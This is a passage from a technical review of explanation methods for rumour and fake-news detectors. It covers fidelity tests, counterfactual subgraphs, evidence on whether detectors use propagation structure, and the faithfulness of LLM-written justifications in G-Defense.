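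Di Mauro and colleagues built one ranking of edges for each of two types of removal, then tested each ranking under both types. In nine of 11 combinations of dataset and network, each ranking had higher fidelity under the type of removal used to build it. The networks in those combinations used the same general designs as the rumour detectors, either normalising messages by the number of links or using attention. In networks that simply add up messages, the two types of removal gave the same results, as the team had proved they would. The datasets included molecules and artificial graphs but no rumour threads. A fidelity score should therefore come with a precise account of what the tester removed, but Chin and Lee don't explain what happens to the replies beneath a post when they remove the post.

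Removal also produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. Without "poisoned" and "hiding", the Riverside post becomes "the tap water is and the council is it". A verdict may change because the deleted words were important or because the detector handles broken text erratically. CT-LRP's deletions are slightly less disruptive because they happen after BERT has processed the full post, but this also leaves traces of the deleted words in the remaining vectors.

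Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, measured how far this problem can distort fidelity. They used graphs where the correct explanation was known, such as molecules with a chemical group that makes them mutagenic, and made the explanations progressively worse by dropping correct edges and adding wrong ones. Fidelity should fall steadily as the errors increase, giving a correlation of −1. In eight tests with two types of network, the correlation for the usual removal measure ranged from −1 to +1 and was positive in four, meaning that worse explanations tended to get better scores in those tests.

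To fix this, they removed a random tenth of the marked edges at a time and averaged the effect over many tries, which keeps the graph close to its original form. The correlation was then between −0.99 and −1 in seven of the eight tests. A similar test for CT-LRP would remove a few marked words at a time. It should also remove the same number of random words as a control, because Chin and Lee don't report how many verdicts change when random words are deleted.

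### Faithful explanations of wrong verdicts

On PHEME, the detectors in the main experiments were right only about 42% of the time, while labelling every thread in the extended PHEME collection a non-rumour would be right 63% of the time. The comparison is rough because the detectors' accuracy is averaged over nine events of very different sizes. Chin and Lee averaged word vectors because this worked best overall, but on PHEME other ways of combining the vectors raised the accuracy of at least one detector, BiGCN, from 41.6% to 57.9%.

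CT-LRP can therefore give a faithful explanation of a mistake. A reader who sees "hiding" highlighted under a "false" verdict may take it as evidence about the water, but it shows only that the detector associates the word with false rumours. The same highlight could help an engineer. Nearly all of PHEME's rumours about Prince are false, for instance, so a highlight on the singer's name might reveal that a detector had only learned to recognise the event. Chin and Lee argue that CT-LRP can expose such biases, but they don't test whether engineers find more of them when they use it.

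A detector's accuracy is also a poor guide to how well CT-LRP explains it. EBGCN and ClaHi-GAT had the same accuracy on PHEME, but fidelity was 0.111 for one and 0.482 for the other. Part of the difference could come from how confident the detectors were, since a verdict that scored only slightly above the alternatives is easier to change. The paper doesn't report fidelity separately for right and wrong verdicts, or for confident and uncertain ones.

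CT-LRP also treats the links in a thread as fixed. Relevance flows along them, but they get no scores of their own. It can highlight "normal" in reply C without showing whether it mattered that C answered A's request for a source. Chin and Lee acknowledge this and suggest scoring edges or subgraphs in future work. (Whether links matter to these detectors at all is a separate question.)

### Selecting posts that would change the verdict

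Zhang and colleagues' system, DCE-RD, selects groups of connected posts and uses them within the detector. A language network first turns each post into an embedding, and a graph network with attention then passes messages through the thread. The system uses the results to weight each post, then samples a fixed share of the posts. Repeating this produces several subgraphs, usually two to six.

Posts with larger weights are more likely to be sampled. If replies A, B and C have weights of 1, 1 and 2, reply C has a 2/4 chance of being picked first. Reply A then has a 1/2 chance of being picked second, so the chance of picking C and then A is 1/4. In practice, the system adds random noise to the logarithm of each weight and picks the posts with the highest totals, which gives the same probabilities. A smooth approximation of this step lets training adjust the weights.

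For each subgraph, the system also forms a remainder, which consists of the rest of the thread and always includes the source post. Training then has three goals:

- The selected subgraphs should lead to the correct label.
- The remainders should lead to the opposite label.
- The subgraphs should differ from one another.

For the third goal, Zhang and colleagues draw on determinantal point processes, which make a varied set more likely than a repetitive one. For two items with similarity s, the probability of choosing both is proportional to 1 − s². That factor is 1 for unrelated items, 0.36 for items with a similarity of 0.8, and 0 for identical ones.

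But the printed formula appears to do the reverse. It adds the differences between two subgraphs' eigenvalues and subtracts the similarity of their eigenvectors. (Eigenvalues and eigenvectors are numbers and directions that summarise a matrix.) Training minimises the result, which is lowest when the subgraphs are identical. The surrounding text also describes "matching" the eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The formula may be a misprint, since the paper's classification formulas also contain a sign error, but the paper includes no measurement of how varied the subgraphs turned out to be.

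The system reaches a verdict by combining the subgraphs' embeddings, giving more weight to those furthest from the others. A subgraph can therefore have more influence simply because it is unusual.

### Tests of DCE-RD

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on Weibo and on MC-Fake, a collection of Twitter threads about topics such as politics and COVID-19. Both tests used two labels, true and false, but the "true rumours" in the Weibo set are its non-rumours. The table compares the full system's accuracy with that of two reduced versions and the best competing detector on each collection.

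| Version | MC-Fake | Weibo |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.903 | 0.933 |
| One subgraph only | 0.890 | 0.927 |
| No diversity term | 0.886 | 0.917 |
| Best competing detector | 0.877 | 0.922 |

The full system was also more accurate than its competitors when all of them had only the first few hours of posts, and its performance stayed fairly stable when the team added random noise to the input. These are good results for a detector, and they suggest that the diversity term helps in some way, whatever its formula does.

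None of the tests covers the explanations, however. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes two common measures for counterfactuals on graphs. Validity is the share of graphs for which a method finds a change that flips the verdict, and explanation size is the number of edges the method adds or removes. Zhang and colleagues report neither measure and do not test the explanations on readers. Training encourages the remainders to flip the verdict, but without a validity figure, readers cannot tell how often they do.

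The subgraphs may also be too large to read. Zhang and colleagues typically tried subgraphs containing 10% to 90% of a thread's posts, and don't report which share they settled on. An average Weibo thread has 816 posts, so even a 10% subgraph would contain about 82. The system can't explain a verdict on a post that has no replies, and the team removed such threads from MC-Fake. After this and other cleaning, 8,347 of the original 28,334 events remained.

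*CausalMamba* (2025), which presents a newer detector, describes a similar-sounding test in which removing the three most influential posts from its graph of a rumour breaks the graph into pieces. Removing well-connected posts tends to do this whether or not the detector relied on them, so the test doesn't show which posts drove the verdict. In the Riverside thread, deleting reply A disconnects reply C, but the verdict might stay the same.

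### When the selection gives away the answer

DCE-RD computes its verdict from the selected subgraphs, but they may not be the real reason for it. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that this can happen in networks that first select part of a graph and then classify it. Suppose every thread contained one reply that said "wow" and one that said "ok". The selecting part of the network could use the whole thread to predict whether the claim was true, then select "ok" for true and "wow" for false. The classifying part would only have to detect which reply it had received. The verdicts could be perfectly accurate, but the selected replies would not show what in the thread led to them.

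Azzolin and colleagues prove that several existing designs can reach the best possible accuracy in this way. They also found examples in networks after ordinary training. One network classified 87% of handwritten digit images correctly while highlighting background pixels. Another classified sentences by sentiment with 82.5% accuracy while highlighting punctuation and common words such as "the", although the team had made it select an unusually small part of each sentence.

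A removal test is poorly suited to catching this, because deleting "wow" can change the verdict even though the word was only a signal. Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to give false explanations for molecules, and the standard removal test rejected only about 5% of those explanations. Their own test keeps the explanation and varies how much of the remaining graph is kept with it. If the verdict changes, the explanation must have left out something important. This test rejected 94% to 97% of the false explanations, but it can also reject good ones when the network handles partial graphs badly.

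They did not test DCE-RD, so we don't know whether it has this problem. But its selector also reads the whole thread first. If the selected posts keep their embeddings from that step, those embeddings contain information from posts outside the subgraph. In the earlier message-passing example, reply C affected the source post's value after two rounds, so a subgraph without C could still include the effect of the doubt expressed in C.

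Training on the remainders can also make a flipped verdict less informative. Suppose the Riverside claim is false and the system selects replies A and C. The remainder contains the source post and reply B, in which a user promises to warn the neighbours. Nothing in it shows that the water is poisoned, so the sensible label would be "unverified", but DCE-RD has only two labels and training pushes the network towards labelling the remainder "true". If the verdict then flips, the network may only have learned to reverse its answer when certain posts are missing.

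### The dispute over counterfactuals

Nguyen and colleagues' objection that counterfactuals don't show what led to a verdict holds in some cases. Suppose a detector labels any thread with fewer than three replies "unverified", whatever the replies contain. Removing reply B would change the Riverside verdict from "false" to "unverified", and a counterfactual explanation might highlight B's promise to warn the neighbours, even though the verdict changed only because the thread was left with two replies.

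Counterfactuals can also miss a real cause. If the detector labels a claim false whenever at least one reply expresses doubt, then replies A and C are each enough for the verdict. Removing just one of them doesn't change the verdict, so a search that removes only one reply at a time would miss both.

The best argument for Zhang and colleagues' approach is that showing several counterfactuals can help here. If the verdict changes only when both A and C are removed, either reply was enough to support it, but if removing either one changes it, the verdict depended on both. An engineer who sees all the minimal sets of posts that flip a verdict can work out much of the rule behind it. DCE-RD doesn't offer this, because it fixes the size of its subgraphs in advance instead of searching for minimal ones.

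Some flips may also be accidents. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) proposes that most graphs very similar to a counterfactual should also get the changed verdict, and that the flip should carry over to other models. For the Riverside thread, an engineer could remove A and C, slightly reword reply B and check that the label still changes. If a trivial edit returned the label to "false", the original flip would be weak evidence that A and C mattered.

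Nguyen and colleagues' objection applies at least as strongly to their own method, since similar past rumours show neither what led to a verdict nor what would change it. It also applies to the fidelity score that Chin and Lee use, because deleting words and checking the verdict is a counterfactual test. LRP is meant to describe what led to the verdict by following the detector's calculations backwards, but researchers usually check its results by removing something and seeing what changes.

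## Whether detectors use the shape of a rumour's spread

An explanation of the Riverside verdict could show the thread as a tree, with the source post at the top and the replies branching below. A reader would assume that the detector had used the branching to reach its verdict. If it had used only the words, the tree would be misleading as an explanation, even though it showed the thread accurately.

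According to *RumorGuard* (2026), the mainstream approach is to detect rumours from the structure of their spread. *TRGCN* (2026), one of the newer detectors of this kind, labels about 90% of threads correctly on both Twitter15 and Twitter16, and the paper credits graph networks with capturing how messages propagate. But accuracy alone can't show whether a detector relied on the links between posts or on their text.

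### Separating text from links

*RumourGraphXplainer* (Chin, Lim and Lee, 2024) examined whether BiGCN and EBGCN, two of the detectors in the later tests of CT-LRP, use the shape of a rumour's spread. Each has a top-down network, which starts from the source post, and a bottom-up network, which starts from the replies. In both, every post also sends a message to itself, so it keeps some of its own content.

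The team adapted LRP, which traces a label's score back through the network, to follow these routes separately. Relevance that reaches a post through its link to itself counts as a contribution from text. A link between two posts has a contribution score equal to the sum of its weights in the network's two layers, plus the second-layer weights of the links that carry its message onwards. If every weight in the top-down Riverside tree were 0.4, the link from the source to reply A would score 1.2, because the link from A to C passes on what A received. The links to B and C would score 0.8 each.

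This separation is incomplete, because messages between posts also carry text. For example, when reply A's request for a source travels up to the source post, the text measure leaves out the words of that request. The printed formula for links also gives the same scores whichever label is being explained, so any two labels should have identical top links. The paper reports much lower overlaps, such as 0.168 between non-rumour and false rumour in BiGCN's top-down network, so the experiments must have used a different calculation.

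### Which posts support which label

For each thread, Chin and colleagues listed the quarter of posts that contributed most to each label and compared the lists. They measured overlap as the number of posts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In a thread of 20 posts, each list has five. If two lists share four posts, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67, while two random lists would overlap by about 0.15 on average. The team used only threads with at least 20 posts, which left 1,799 from PHEME, or about 28% of the extended collection.

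The table shows the average overlaps for text on PHEME, using the team's version of LRP and Grad-CAM.

| Network | Non-rumour and false (LRP) | False and true (LRP) | Non-rumour and false (Grad-CAM) | False and true (Grad-CAM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGCN, top-down | 0.175 | 0.928 | 0.473 | 0.807 |
| BiGCN, bottom-up | 0.189 | 0.982 | 0.319 | 0.452 |
| EBGCN, top-down | 0.415 | 0.958 | 0.548 | 0.626 |
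| EBGCN, bottom-up | 0.370 | 0.990 | 0.671 | 0.683 |

When LRP is used to list the posts that most support each verdict in BiGCN's top-down network, the lists for "non-rumour" and "false" overlap little more than random lists would, while those for "false" and "true" are almost the same. This suggests that the detector separates rumours from non-rumours but uses nearly the same posts whether it labels a rumour true or false. Highlighting those posts would not show a reader why it chose one of these labels over the other.

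The detector could still tell true rumours from false ones when the same replies rank highest for both labels. If replies A and C add 2 and 3 to the score for "false" but only 1 and 1.5 to the score for "true", they rank highest for both but still push the verdict towards "false". The labels may also depend on different words in the same post. Or the detectors may never have learned the difference, since they labelled only about 42% of PHEME threads correctly in Chin and Lee's later tests. On the Twitter collections, where they were right about 75% of the time, the overlap between "false" and "true" was lower in BiGCN's top-down network, at 0.754, but still 0.935 in its bottom-up network.

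The result also depends on the attribution method. For BiGCN's bottom-up network, the overlap between false and true is 0.452 with Grad-CAM instead of 0.982. For EBGCN's bottom-up network, Grad-CAM gives almost the same overlap for both pairs of labels, so the contrast disappears. Neither method is well supported, since in Chin and Lee's tests, removing the posts that either one ranked highest hardly ever changed BiGCN's verdicts on PHEME.

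### Deleting links and giving them equal weight

Chin and colleagues then changed the links but not the text. They deleted links in one test, set every link's weight to 0.5 in another, and set every link's weight to 2 in a third. They checked whether the same posts still contributed most to each label.

| Network | After deleting links | After equalising weights |
|---|---|---|
| BiGCN, top-down | Similar posts | Similar posts |
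| BiGCN, bottom-up | Different posts | Almost the same posts |
| EBGCN, top-down | Different posts | Different posts |
| EBGCN, bottom-up | Different posts | Almost the same posts |

They conclude that the detectors perform well because they learn better features of the text, not patterns of spread. The tests don't establish this, because they compare lists of posts rather than accuracy, and a list can change while the verdict stays the same. Deleting links also changed the top posts in three of the four networks, so those three evidently used the links in some way.

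The detectors may have used the links mainly to pass text between posts. In the bottom-up network, links carry the words of replies A and B to the source post. Deleting the links stops those words from reaching it, which can change the scores even if the detector has learned nothing about how rumours branch. Equalising the weights keeps every link in place, so the small effect on the bottom-up networks shows only that the exact weights matter little there.

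The team also checked whether the top posts were the best-connected ones. In BiGCN's top-down network, their overlap with the posts that had the most direct replies was between 0.464 and 0.469 for all four labels. In EBGCN's, it was between 0.158 and 0.176, about what random lists would give. The paper prints the same four figures for BiGCN's bottom-up network as for its top-down one, probably by mistake, since a second measure of overlap differs between them. BiGCN seems to favour well-connected posts, but to nearly the same degree for every label. This is some evidence against the idea that it identifies false rumours by a distinctive pattern of spread, although it could be using different patterns around those posts.

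### The case that shape carries information

The best evidence on the other side comes from *A Kernel of Truth* (Rosenfeld, Szanto and Parkes, 2020), which starts from the idea that what people share affects how it spreads. A wedding invitation goes from the couple to each guest and rarely further, so it spreads in a star shape, while a secret that each person tells to one friend forms a chain. The paper examines whether true and false rumours also spread in different shapes, even when the people sharing them don't know which are true.

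Rosenfeld and colleagues used about 126,000 retweet trees, each formed by one tweet and its retweets, that Vosoughi, Roy and Aral had collected for a 2018 study. Six fact-checking sites supplied the verdicts. Rosenfeld's team removed all text, times and identities, and kept trees with at least 600 users for their main tests. They put all the trees for each rumour into either the training set or the test set, so that a model couldn't succeed by remembering the rumour.

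Their method, the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel, describes a tree by counting small patterns. Each user starts with a tag, such as the number of direct retweets they received. In each round, the method adds the neighbours' tags to each user's own. If the Riverside replies were retweets, the source would start with 2, A with 1, and B and C with 0. After one round, B's tag would record a neighbour with 2 and C's a neighbour with 1, so their tags would differ. A classifier then learns from the tag counts.

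| Information available to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| Shape of the tree | 0.27 |
| How many accounts each user follows, in broad ranges, without links | 0.68 |
| The same ranges and the shape | 0.77 |

A model would get the score of 0.16 by labelling every rumour true if about 9% of the trees carried true rumours, so F1 here presumably measures how well the model finds the true ones. Using size, depth or width alone worked about as well as using no information, and combining 32 such measures hardly helped.

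Shape alone therefore carries only a little information. A model would have an F1 of 0.27 if it found 27% of the true rumours and 27% of the rumours it labelled true were true. Most of the rise to 0.77 comes from the number of accounts that users follow. Rosenfeld and colleagues treat this number as part of the network because it counts a user's links to other accounts, but it also describes the individual account, as the age of the Riverside account does. Adding the shape to these counts raised F1 by 0.09. A simpler, linear classifier scored 0.68 and gained nothing from larger patterns.

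With only the retweets from the first 24 hours, before 43% of the users had joined the spread, the best model kept 89.4% of its full score. This early signal makes it less likely that the model was detecting reactions to a published fact-check. The collection's creators had also removed retweets posted after a fact-check.

### Size, and guesses about who reshared from whom

The 2018 study found that false rumours spread deeper and more broadly than true ones. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the same data and found that false rumours' larger audiences explained almost all of the difference. If a true and a false story each reached 100 people, their patterns of spread would not reveal which was which (Stanford News, 2021).

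Other collections also show small differences in shape:

- *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) compared reply trees from Chile. False and true content differed clearly in size (p about 0.01), but less clearly in depth and breadth (p about 0.08 and 0.06).
- *Detecting False Rumors from Retweet Dynamics on Social Media* (2022) reports an average depth, on a logarithmic scale, of 1.44 for false rumours and 1.42 for true ones.
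- *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) found longer average paths for false news on Weibo. The two distributions were at most 15.9 percentage points apart. Given equal numbers of true and false stories, a single cut-off on path length could therefore classify at most 58% of them correctly.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' result can still hold despite this, because their method counts finer patterns than depth or breadth. *Spectral Analysis of Fake News Propagation* (2026) shows two nine-node trees with identical summary statistics but different overall structure. However, Rosenfeld and colleagues' main test did not match true and false rumours by size, and the pattern counts include information about size. Size alone predicted little in their tests, but it could have helped in combination with other patterns.

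The retweet trees are also partly guesswork. If someone reshares the Riverside post after seeing a friend's retweet, Twitter's data links the reshare to the original account, not the friend. The creators of the 2018 collection therefore inferred the missing links from the times of the retweets and from who followed whom. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt trees from the same collection under different assumptions. For trees with more than about 100 users, on average less than 20% of all the links found across the original and new versions appeared in both. Rosenfeld and colleagues' main tests used only trees with at least 600 users.

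Nobody knows which version is right, because the data don't include the true paths. A tree built by a consistent rule can still help predict a verdict, but some of its predictive power may come from the timing and follower information used to build it. A diagram of the tree could also show readers a chain of retweets that never happened. Reply threads avoid this problem because the data link each reply to the post it answers.

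### Tests that shuffle the structure

More recent experiments have tested whether detectors need the real links. In *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, Karn and Jensen (2025) compared five graph networks with a model that averages the features of all the nodes and ignores the links. They used GossipCop and PolitiFact, two collections of news stories and their spread on Twitter.

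On GossipCop, the graph networks were 91.2% to 96.1% accurate, and the model without links was 90.8% accurate. (The paper's text gives 93.87% for that model, which would make the largest gap about two points instead of five.) When Karn and Jensen rewired the links at random, accuracy stayed above 90%. When they shuffled the features between nodes across the whole collection, two common designs did no better than guessing. Two others stayed near 80%, perhaps because fake and real stories differ in the size or density of their graphs. This fits Juul and Ugander's finding that size is the main structural difference between them.

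The PolitiFact results were similar but less certain, because the dataset has only 314 graphs. In an average GossipCop graph, about 77% of the other nodes connect directly to the news story, compared with 61% in PolitiFact. This leaves little structure to learn from, especially on GossipCop. Cui and Jia (2025) likewise found in *Propagation Tree Is Not Deep* that most posts in rumour threads reply directly to the source.

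Graph networks can use structure when the features are uninformative. Karn and Jensen generated artificial graphs in which one class was densely connected and the other was star-shaped. With informative features, every model was almost perfect. With random features, the model that did not use links performed no better than chance, while the graph networks still did well. However, real rumours do not differ as obviously as these graphs.

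*Enhancing Rumor Detection Methods with Propagation Structure Infused Language Model* (2025) offers some evidence that reply links matter. Its language model is trained on tweets to recognise which posts belong to the same conversation and which posts reply to which. Removing this training lowered BiGCN's accuracy from 86.6% to 85.0% on Twitter15 and from 89.2% to 87.3% on Twitter16. But the training also changes how the model represents each post's text, so the gain may come from understanding replies in context rather than recognising a pattern of spread.

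Detectors are even less likely to learn patterns of spread when they can use shortcuts in the data, such as recognising the event. In *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, Wu and Hooi (2022) used Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME to test leading detectors on events that were not in the training data. The detectors' accuracy fell by more than 40%, to about the level of a simple neural classifier.

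### How both findings can hold

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested whether the shape of a rumour's spread contains information about its truth, using a classifier that had no text. Chin and colleagues tested how two detectors behave when they also have the text. A detector can ignore a weak clue if a stronger one is available. The studies' results may also depend on tree size. Rosenfeld and colleagues used trees of at least 600 users, whereas PHEME threads average 16 posts, and even in the 2018 collection only 4% of trees have 25 users or more. A pattern that is detectable in a very large retweet tree may not exist in a short conversation.

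Karn and Jensen's results do not show what a particular detector does either. They appear to have trained new models on the rewired graphs. A model trained on meaningless links can learn to depend on the text instead, but one trained on real links might still use them. An engineer can check an explanation by rewiring the threads given to the finished detector, without retraining it, and seeing whether its verdicts change. In the Riverside thread, this could mean attaching reply C to the source instead of to reply A. If many such changes across many threads made no difference, the explanation should not present a drawing of the branches as a reason for the verdict.

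If the verdicts did change, the engineer would still have to find out which pattern mattered. Rosenfeld and colleagues tried to do this with simple models that could use only a few patterns each. Models trained on different random splits of the data were about equally accurate but selected very different patterns. Many of these patterns described individual users and included no links.

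## Explaining a verdict from a graph of evidence

The way a rumour spreads is only indirect evidence of whether it is true. The Riverside replies show how three people reacted to the claim about the water, but the water company's test results would be much better evidence. Some systems therefore build their graph from facts or news reports instead of accounts and replies.

### Facts from crowd workers

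Kou, Shang and colleagues built HC-COVID (2022) to detect and explain misleading claims about COVID-19 on social media. Expert and non-expert crowd workers supply facts about the disease, which the system joins into a knowledge graph. In such a graph, the nodes are things like diseases and drugs, and the edges are the relations between them.

Suppose workers have entered the facts that a virus causes COVID-19 and that antibiotics don't work against viruses. If a post claims that antibiotics cure COVID-19, a system can find both terms in the graph, follow the edges between them and show the user these two facts as the reason for its verdict. The user can check either fact elsewhere, but can't do that with an attribution score for a reply. In tests on two public collections of social media data, HC-COVID was more accurate than the systems its designers compared it with, and the designers also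 found its explanations better.

Matching a claim to a knowledge graph is harder than the antibiotics example suggests. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes early methods that score the path between a claim's terms. A path through a general node, such as "medicine", counts as weaker support because such a node is linked to almost everything. Later methods also compare the meaning of the edges with the relation in the claim. These methods often assume that a claim contains a single fact and that its terms are in the graph.

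General facts about a virus can help check many rumours, so it makes sense to pay people to collect them in advance. But checking the Riverside rumour requires knowing the current state of one town's water, which nobody would have entered in a knowledge graph before the rumour began.

### Arguing both sides of each sub-claim

*A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes G-Defense, which works from unverified web reports and so doesn't need a store of agreed facts. The language model GPT-3.5 performs most of the steps. It splits a claim into two or more sub-claims and draws arrows to show which depend on which. The Riverside claim might become "the tap water is poisoned", "the council knows" and "the council is hiding it", with an arrow from each to the next. The system also adds an arrow from every sub-claim to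 the full claim.

To find evidence, G-Defense splits the reports into sentences and, for each sub-claim, picks the five with the closest embeddings. This selects sentences on the right topic, whether or not they are reliable or current. For "the tap water is poisoned", a sentence from the two-year-old article about contamination in Riverside would match closely.

GPT-3.5 then writes two explanations for each sub-claim from the same five sentences. The prompt asks it to justify the label "true" in one and "false" in the other. Wang and colleagues expect the explanation for the correct label to be more informative and sounder because it has better evidence behind it. Comparing the quality of explanations has an advantage over counting reports, since many reports may repeat a false claim while only one investigates it.

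To test this assumption, the team asked GPT-4 to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. For true claims, Llama 3.1's explanations scored 4.33 for soundness when they argued for "true" and 3.57 when they argued for "false". GPT-3.5's explanations also usually scored higher when they argued for the correct verdict, but its arguments that true claims were false still averaged 4.30. A model that can defend the wrong answer this well could also write a convincing explanation for a wrong verdict.

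The verdict comes from Flan-T5, a smaller language model that the team trained on labelled claims. It takes as input the claim, the sub-claims, both sets of explanations and a written description of the arrows, and outputs a label. GPT-3.5 then takes this label and generates the explanation for the user.

### Accuracy on Snopes and PolitiFact claims

The team tested G-Defense on two datasets. RAWFC has 2,012 claims from Snopes, labelled false, half true or true. It is separate from the Snopes collection used to test the similar-rumour method. LIAR-RAW has 12,590 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with six labels from "pants-fire" to "true". Both datasets include web reports, but not those from fact-checking sites or those published after the official fact-check.

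The table shows F1 averaged over the labels. CofCED is an older system that extracts sentences from the reports. L-Defense is the team's earlier system, which produces arguments for and against the claim without splitting it.

| System | RAWFC | LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with all the reports | 0.393 | 0.219 |
| GPT-3.5 with the claim only | 0.444 | 0.251 |
| CofCED | 0.511 | 0.289 |
| L-Defense (GPT-3.5) | 0.612 | 0.305 |
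| G-Defense (GPT-3.5) | 0.643 | 0.316 |
| G-Defense (Llama 3.1) | 0.608 | 0.325 |

G-Defense clearly beats the older system, but it still gets more than a third of the RAWFC claims wrong. GPT-3.5 did worse when given all the reports than when given none, so it matters which evidence is selected.

The team also removed parts of G-Defense one at a time. The full system scored 0.657 on RAWFC. Removing any one of the sub-claims, the retrieved evidence or the competing explanations lowered the score to about 0.56, while removing the arrows between sub-claims lowered it to 0.634. The arrows, which make the evidence a graph, therefore contribute much less than the text in it. Their removal also lowered the score on LIAR-RAW, but the drop of 0.023 on RAWFC is small for a test set of about 200 claims.

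*REFLEX* (Kong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) scored 0.650 on RAWFC without retrieving any evidence, and the test set is too small to separate this from G-Defense's score. It trained the small language model Llama 2 on claims with human-written explanations, then adjusted the model's internal activations to bring its explanations into line with its verdicts. Adding evidence lowered the untrained model's score from 0.356 to 0.271, but raised the score of a model trained to give only verdicts from 0.264 to 0.449.

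A system without evidence must rely on what the language model learned in training, and perhaps on the style of the claims. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5's training data may have included similar claims. Filtering the reports by date can't remove any fact-checks already in that data. Good scores on old Snopes claims may therefore overstate how well either system would handle a new rumour, because the training data can't include evidence that doesn't exist yet.

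### An explanation written to fit the verdict

The final prompt gives GPT-3.5 the graph and the verdict, with instructions to say whether each sub-claim is true and to write a short rationale for the verdict. The resulting text justifies a decision that another model has already made.

Flan-T5 affects G-Defense's final text only through the label in GPT-3.5's prompt. If Flan-T5 were replaced with a random choice of label, the prompt would be exactly the same whenever the two labels matched. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a proper check must be able to refute an explanation, and cites earlier work showing that a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same when the model's weights are randomised. G-Defense's final text would fail such a check for any claim where the two labels matched.

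The graph shown to the user has the same problem. GPT-3.5, not Flan-T5, labels each sub-claim true or false, and it does so after being given the overall verdict. The system then removes the explanations that disagree with those labels, so the user sees only one side of the argument, although Flan-T5 received both. Because the graph shows the labelled sub-claims with arrows leading to the verdict, a reader would naturally assume that the system judged the sub-claims first and then combined them.

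One of the team's examples is the true claim that a newly discovered amphibian was named *Dermophis donaldtrumpi* as an unflattering reference to the US president. One explanation is that the company that paid for the naming rights chose the name because of his position on climate change. The opposing explanation is that no such species exists. G-Defense labelled the claim true and dropped the denial. If Flan-T5 had chosen "false", GPT-3.5 would have had to justify that label and could have used the denial to do so.

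The sub-claim explanations that remain in the graph are more likely to be faithful than the final text, because Flan-T5 received them as input. But it also received the explanations that the system removed, and the graph doesn't show which ones affected the verdict. Researchers could test this by deleting one explanation at a time and rerunning Flan-T5 to see whether the label changes. They could then check whether the final text mentions the explanations whose deletion changed the label.

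A similar test in emotion recognition gave a poor result. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) describes a system that recognises emotions in faces and names the facial movements behind its answer. The researchers removed a movement from the input to a text generator trained to name these movements, but the generator dropped it from the explanation only 6% of the time. It had learned which movements usually occur together and named those instead. Likewise, GPT-3.5 could give the usual reasons for doubting a water scare even if Flan-T5 had labelled it false for other reasons.

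More training doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained models so that the results of automatic checks could be predicted from the internal representations of their explanations. In an experiment with computer code, these predictions were 98.6% accurate, yet the explanations fluently described unrelated algorithms. Kong and colleagues' work has a related limitation, because by "faithfulness" they mean mainly that an explanation is logical and agrees with the verdict, which doesn't establish that it gives the model's actual reasons.

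A justification written after the verdict can still be useful. Professional fact-checkers write such justifications too, and those interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) described presenting the public with a clear argument based on evidence. But fact-checkers who can't find a sound argument for a verdict can change it. One interviewee recalled redoing a check about seven times as a story went through new drafts. G-Defense has no step for revising its verdict, and its final prompt doesn't let GPT-3.5 answer that the evidence fails to support that verdict.

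In the team's examples, readers can't judge the justification for themselves because the graph contains GPT-3.5's explanations but not the retrieved sentences or their sources. One explanation refers to "multiple studies mentioned in the sentences", which the reader can't see. Showing the five sentences with links to their sources would be a simple improvement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which two types of explanation were about equally useful, possibly because participants could easily open the evidence and make up for the weaknesses of either.

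### How the explanations scored

Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate the explanations for RAWFC from 1 to 5. The first row of the table is for explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote when given the correct verdict.

| Explanations from | Misleading (lower is better) | Informative | Sound | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, told the correct verdict | 1.52 | 4.46 | 4.73 | 4.72 |
| G-Defense | 1.87 | 4.60 | 4.72 | 4.70 |
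| L-Defense (GPT-3.5) | 1.91 | 4.17 | 4.41 | 4.49 |
| GPT-3.5 with the claim only | 1.97 | 4.00 | 4.44 | 4.68 |
| CofCED | 2.74 | 2.89 | 1.93 | 2.46 |

G-Defense's explanations scored almost the same for soundness as those from a model that was given the right answer, even though more than a third of G-Defense's verdicts were wrong. A high soundness score therefore gives a reader little reason to trust the verdict. The misleadingness score differs between the two models because it measures whether the explanation agrees with the true label. GPT-3.5 produced these scores, and it had also written most of the text it was scoring.

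Five people then rated explanations for 30 of the claims, and their scores followed roughly the same pattern. They often disagreed about individual scores. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.36 for misleadingness and only 0.10 to 0.13 for the other three qualities. They agreed more on how to rank the systems (0.64 to 0.79 on a different measure), perhaps partly because CofCED's disconnected sentences were easy to rank low.

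The same people also judged whether the claims were true. They made fewer mistakes with explanations than without, and slightly fewer with G-Defense's than with L-Defense's. But they appear to have judged the same 30 claims under all three conditions, so familiarity may have helped. The explanations also reveal the verdict, which could improve people's answers even if they ignored the reasons. The team doesn't report separate results for wrong verdicts, where a persuasive justification could do the most harm.

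### When the evidence doesn't exist yet

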